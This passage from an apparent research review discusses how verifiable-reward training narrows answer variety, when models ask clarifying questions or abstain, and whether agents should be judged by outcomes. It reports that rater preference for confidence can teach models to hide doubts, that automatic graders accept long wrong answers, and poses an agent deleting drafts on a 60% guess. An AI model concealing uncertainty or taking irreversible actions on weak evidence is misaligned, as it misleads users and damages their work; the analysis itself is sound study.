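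Seven leading models got 99.1% of the first three difficulty levels right, but their average variety was only 0.23. At the third level, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly, but eight attempts at a graph produced an average of 1.16 different colourings. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished models, so it's unclear from their figures how much of the low variety came from this kind of training.

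Concentration is sometimes harmless. Someone who wants any valid colouring loses nothing if the model always gives the same one, and Hou and Tang point out that ModeBench sometimes counts two routes to the same answer as different solutions. Concentration matters more for underspecified requests, where only one of several plausible readings is right for the person. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is rare.

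d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to store one example of each correct solution the model finds and rehearse them all equally often. In tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, this nearly doubled both the variety of solutions and the share of problems solved within eight attempts, compared with one standard method. When they removed an ingredient or a colour from a task, the model was also more likely to have already produced a solution that still worked. But it can rehearse only solutions it has found at least once, and a checking program can't tell which of them a person would want.

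### What the training signal lacks

Applying these methods to everyday requests requires information that developers seldom have.

CIGAsk requires labels showing which training requests are ambiguous, and people often disagree about that. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels may treat people unevenly if they phrase things differently from the annotators. They suggest estimating ambiguity from how much the model's own answers vary instead. But that would label a request as clear whenever the model repeats the same wrong assumption, and training would then penalise the model for asking.

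Ta and colleagues penalize the assistant for the words it writes, so a short question carries almost no penalty even if the user needs an hour to research the answer. They acknowledge that high-stakes uses may justify more confirmation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward determines the balance between avoiding wrong answers and preserving performance, and a developer has to choose it without knowing what balance users would prefer. Records of when people ignore questions, answer them late or switch them off could help developers choose.

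**Raters who prefer confidence.** If raters prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, training will teach models to hide their doubts. Su and Cardie suggest this is one reason models that recognise ambiguity rarely mention it, but they didn't test the idea. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward models that favour fluent, confident text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence of a related weakness in automatic graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers. But people don't always dislike questions. In the study of everyday decisions, those who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, even though they missed more errors. The person who made the request would be a better rater if they judged the result after using it.

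### Should results decide?

The simplest alternative to these scores is to measure whether people end up with what they wanted. Nobody then has to label requests as ambiguous, a polite but useless question earns no credit, and an agent that guesses well from context doesn't lose marks for not asking. This measure also catches mistakes that separate scores can miss, such as when an agent asks the right question and then moves the wrong files.

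But judging an agent by its results can reward luck. An agent that deletes drafts when there is a 60% chance that deletion is right will get the right result in three cases out of five, and a small test may include none of the rare cases where the loss is severe. Results also depend on what the tester counts. In AM-Bench, for example, counting only completed tasks would hide the broken constraints.

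CIGAsk provides some evidence about training on results alone. The version with neither extra reward, which learned only from its final answers, answered better than it had before this stage of training but asked for clarification on just 8.7% of ambiguous questions. The final answer gave it too little information about which step had helped.

Results on one task may also be a poor guide to performance on another. Näf and colleagues judge filled-in data by how well it matches the whole distribution, because the same data may be used in many later analyses. Developers of general-purpose agents face the same problem, since they can't test every use of an agent's work.

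Developers can use the results to decide whether to release an agent, and the separate scores to decide what to fix. For permanent actions, the test should also score the decision based on the information the agent had at the time. An agent that deletes drafts with only 60% confidence should fail, even if the worker did want them deleted.
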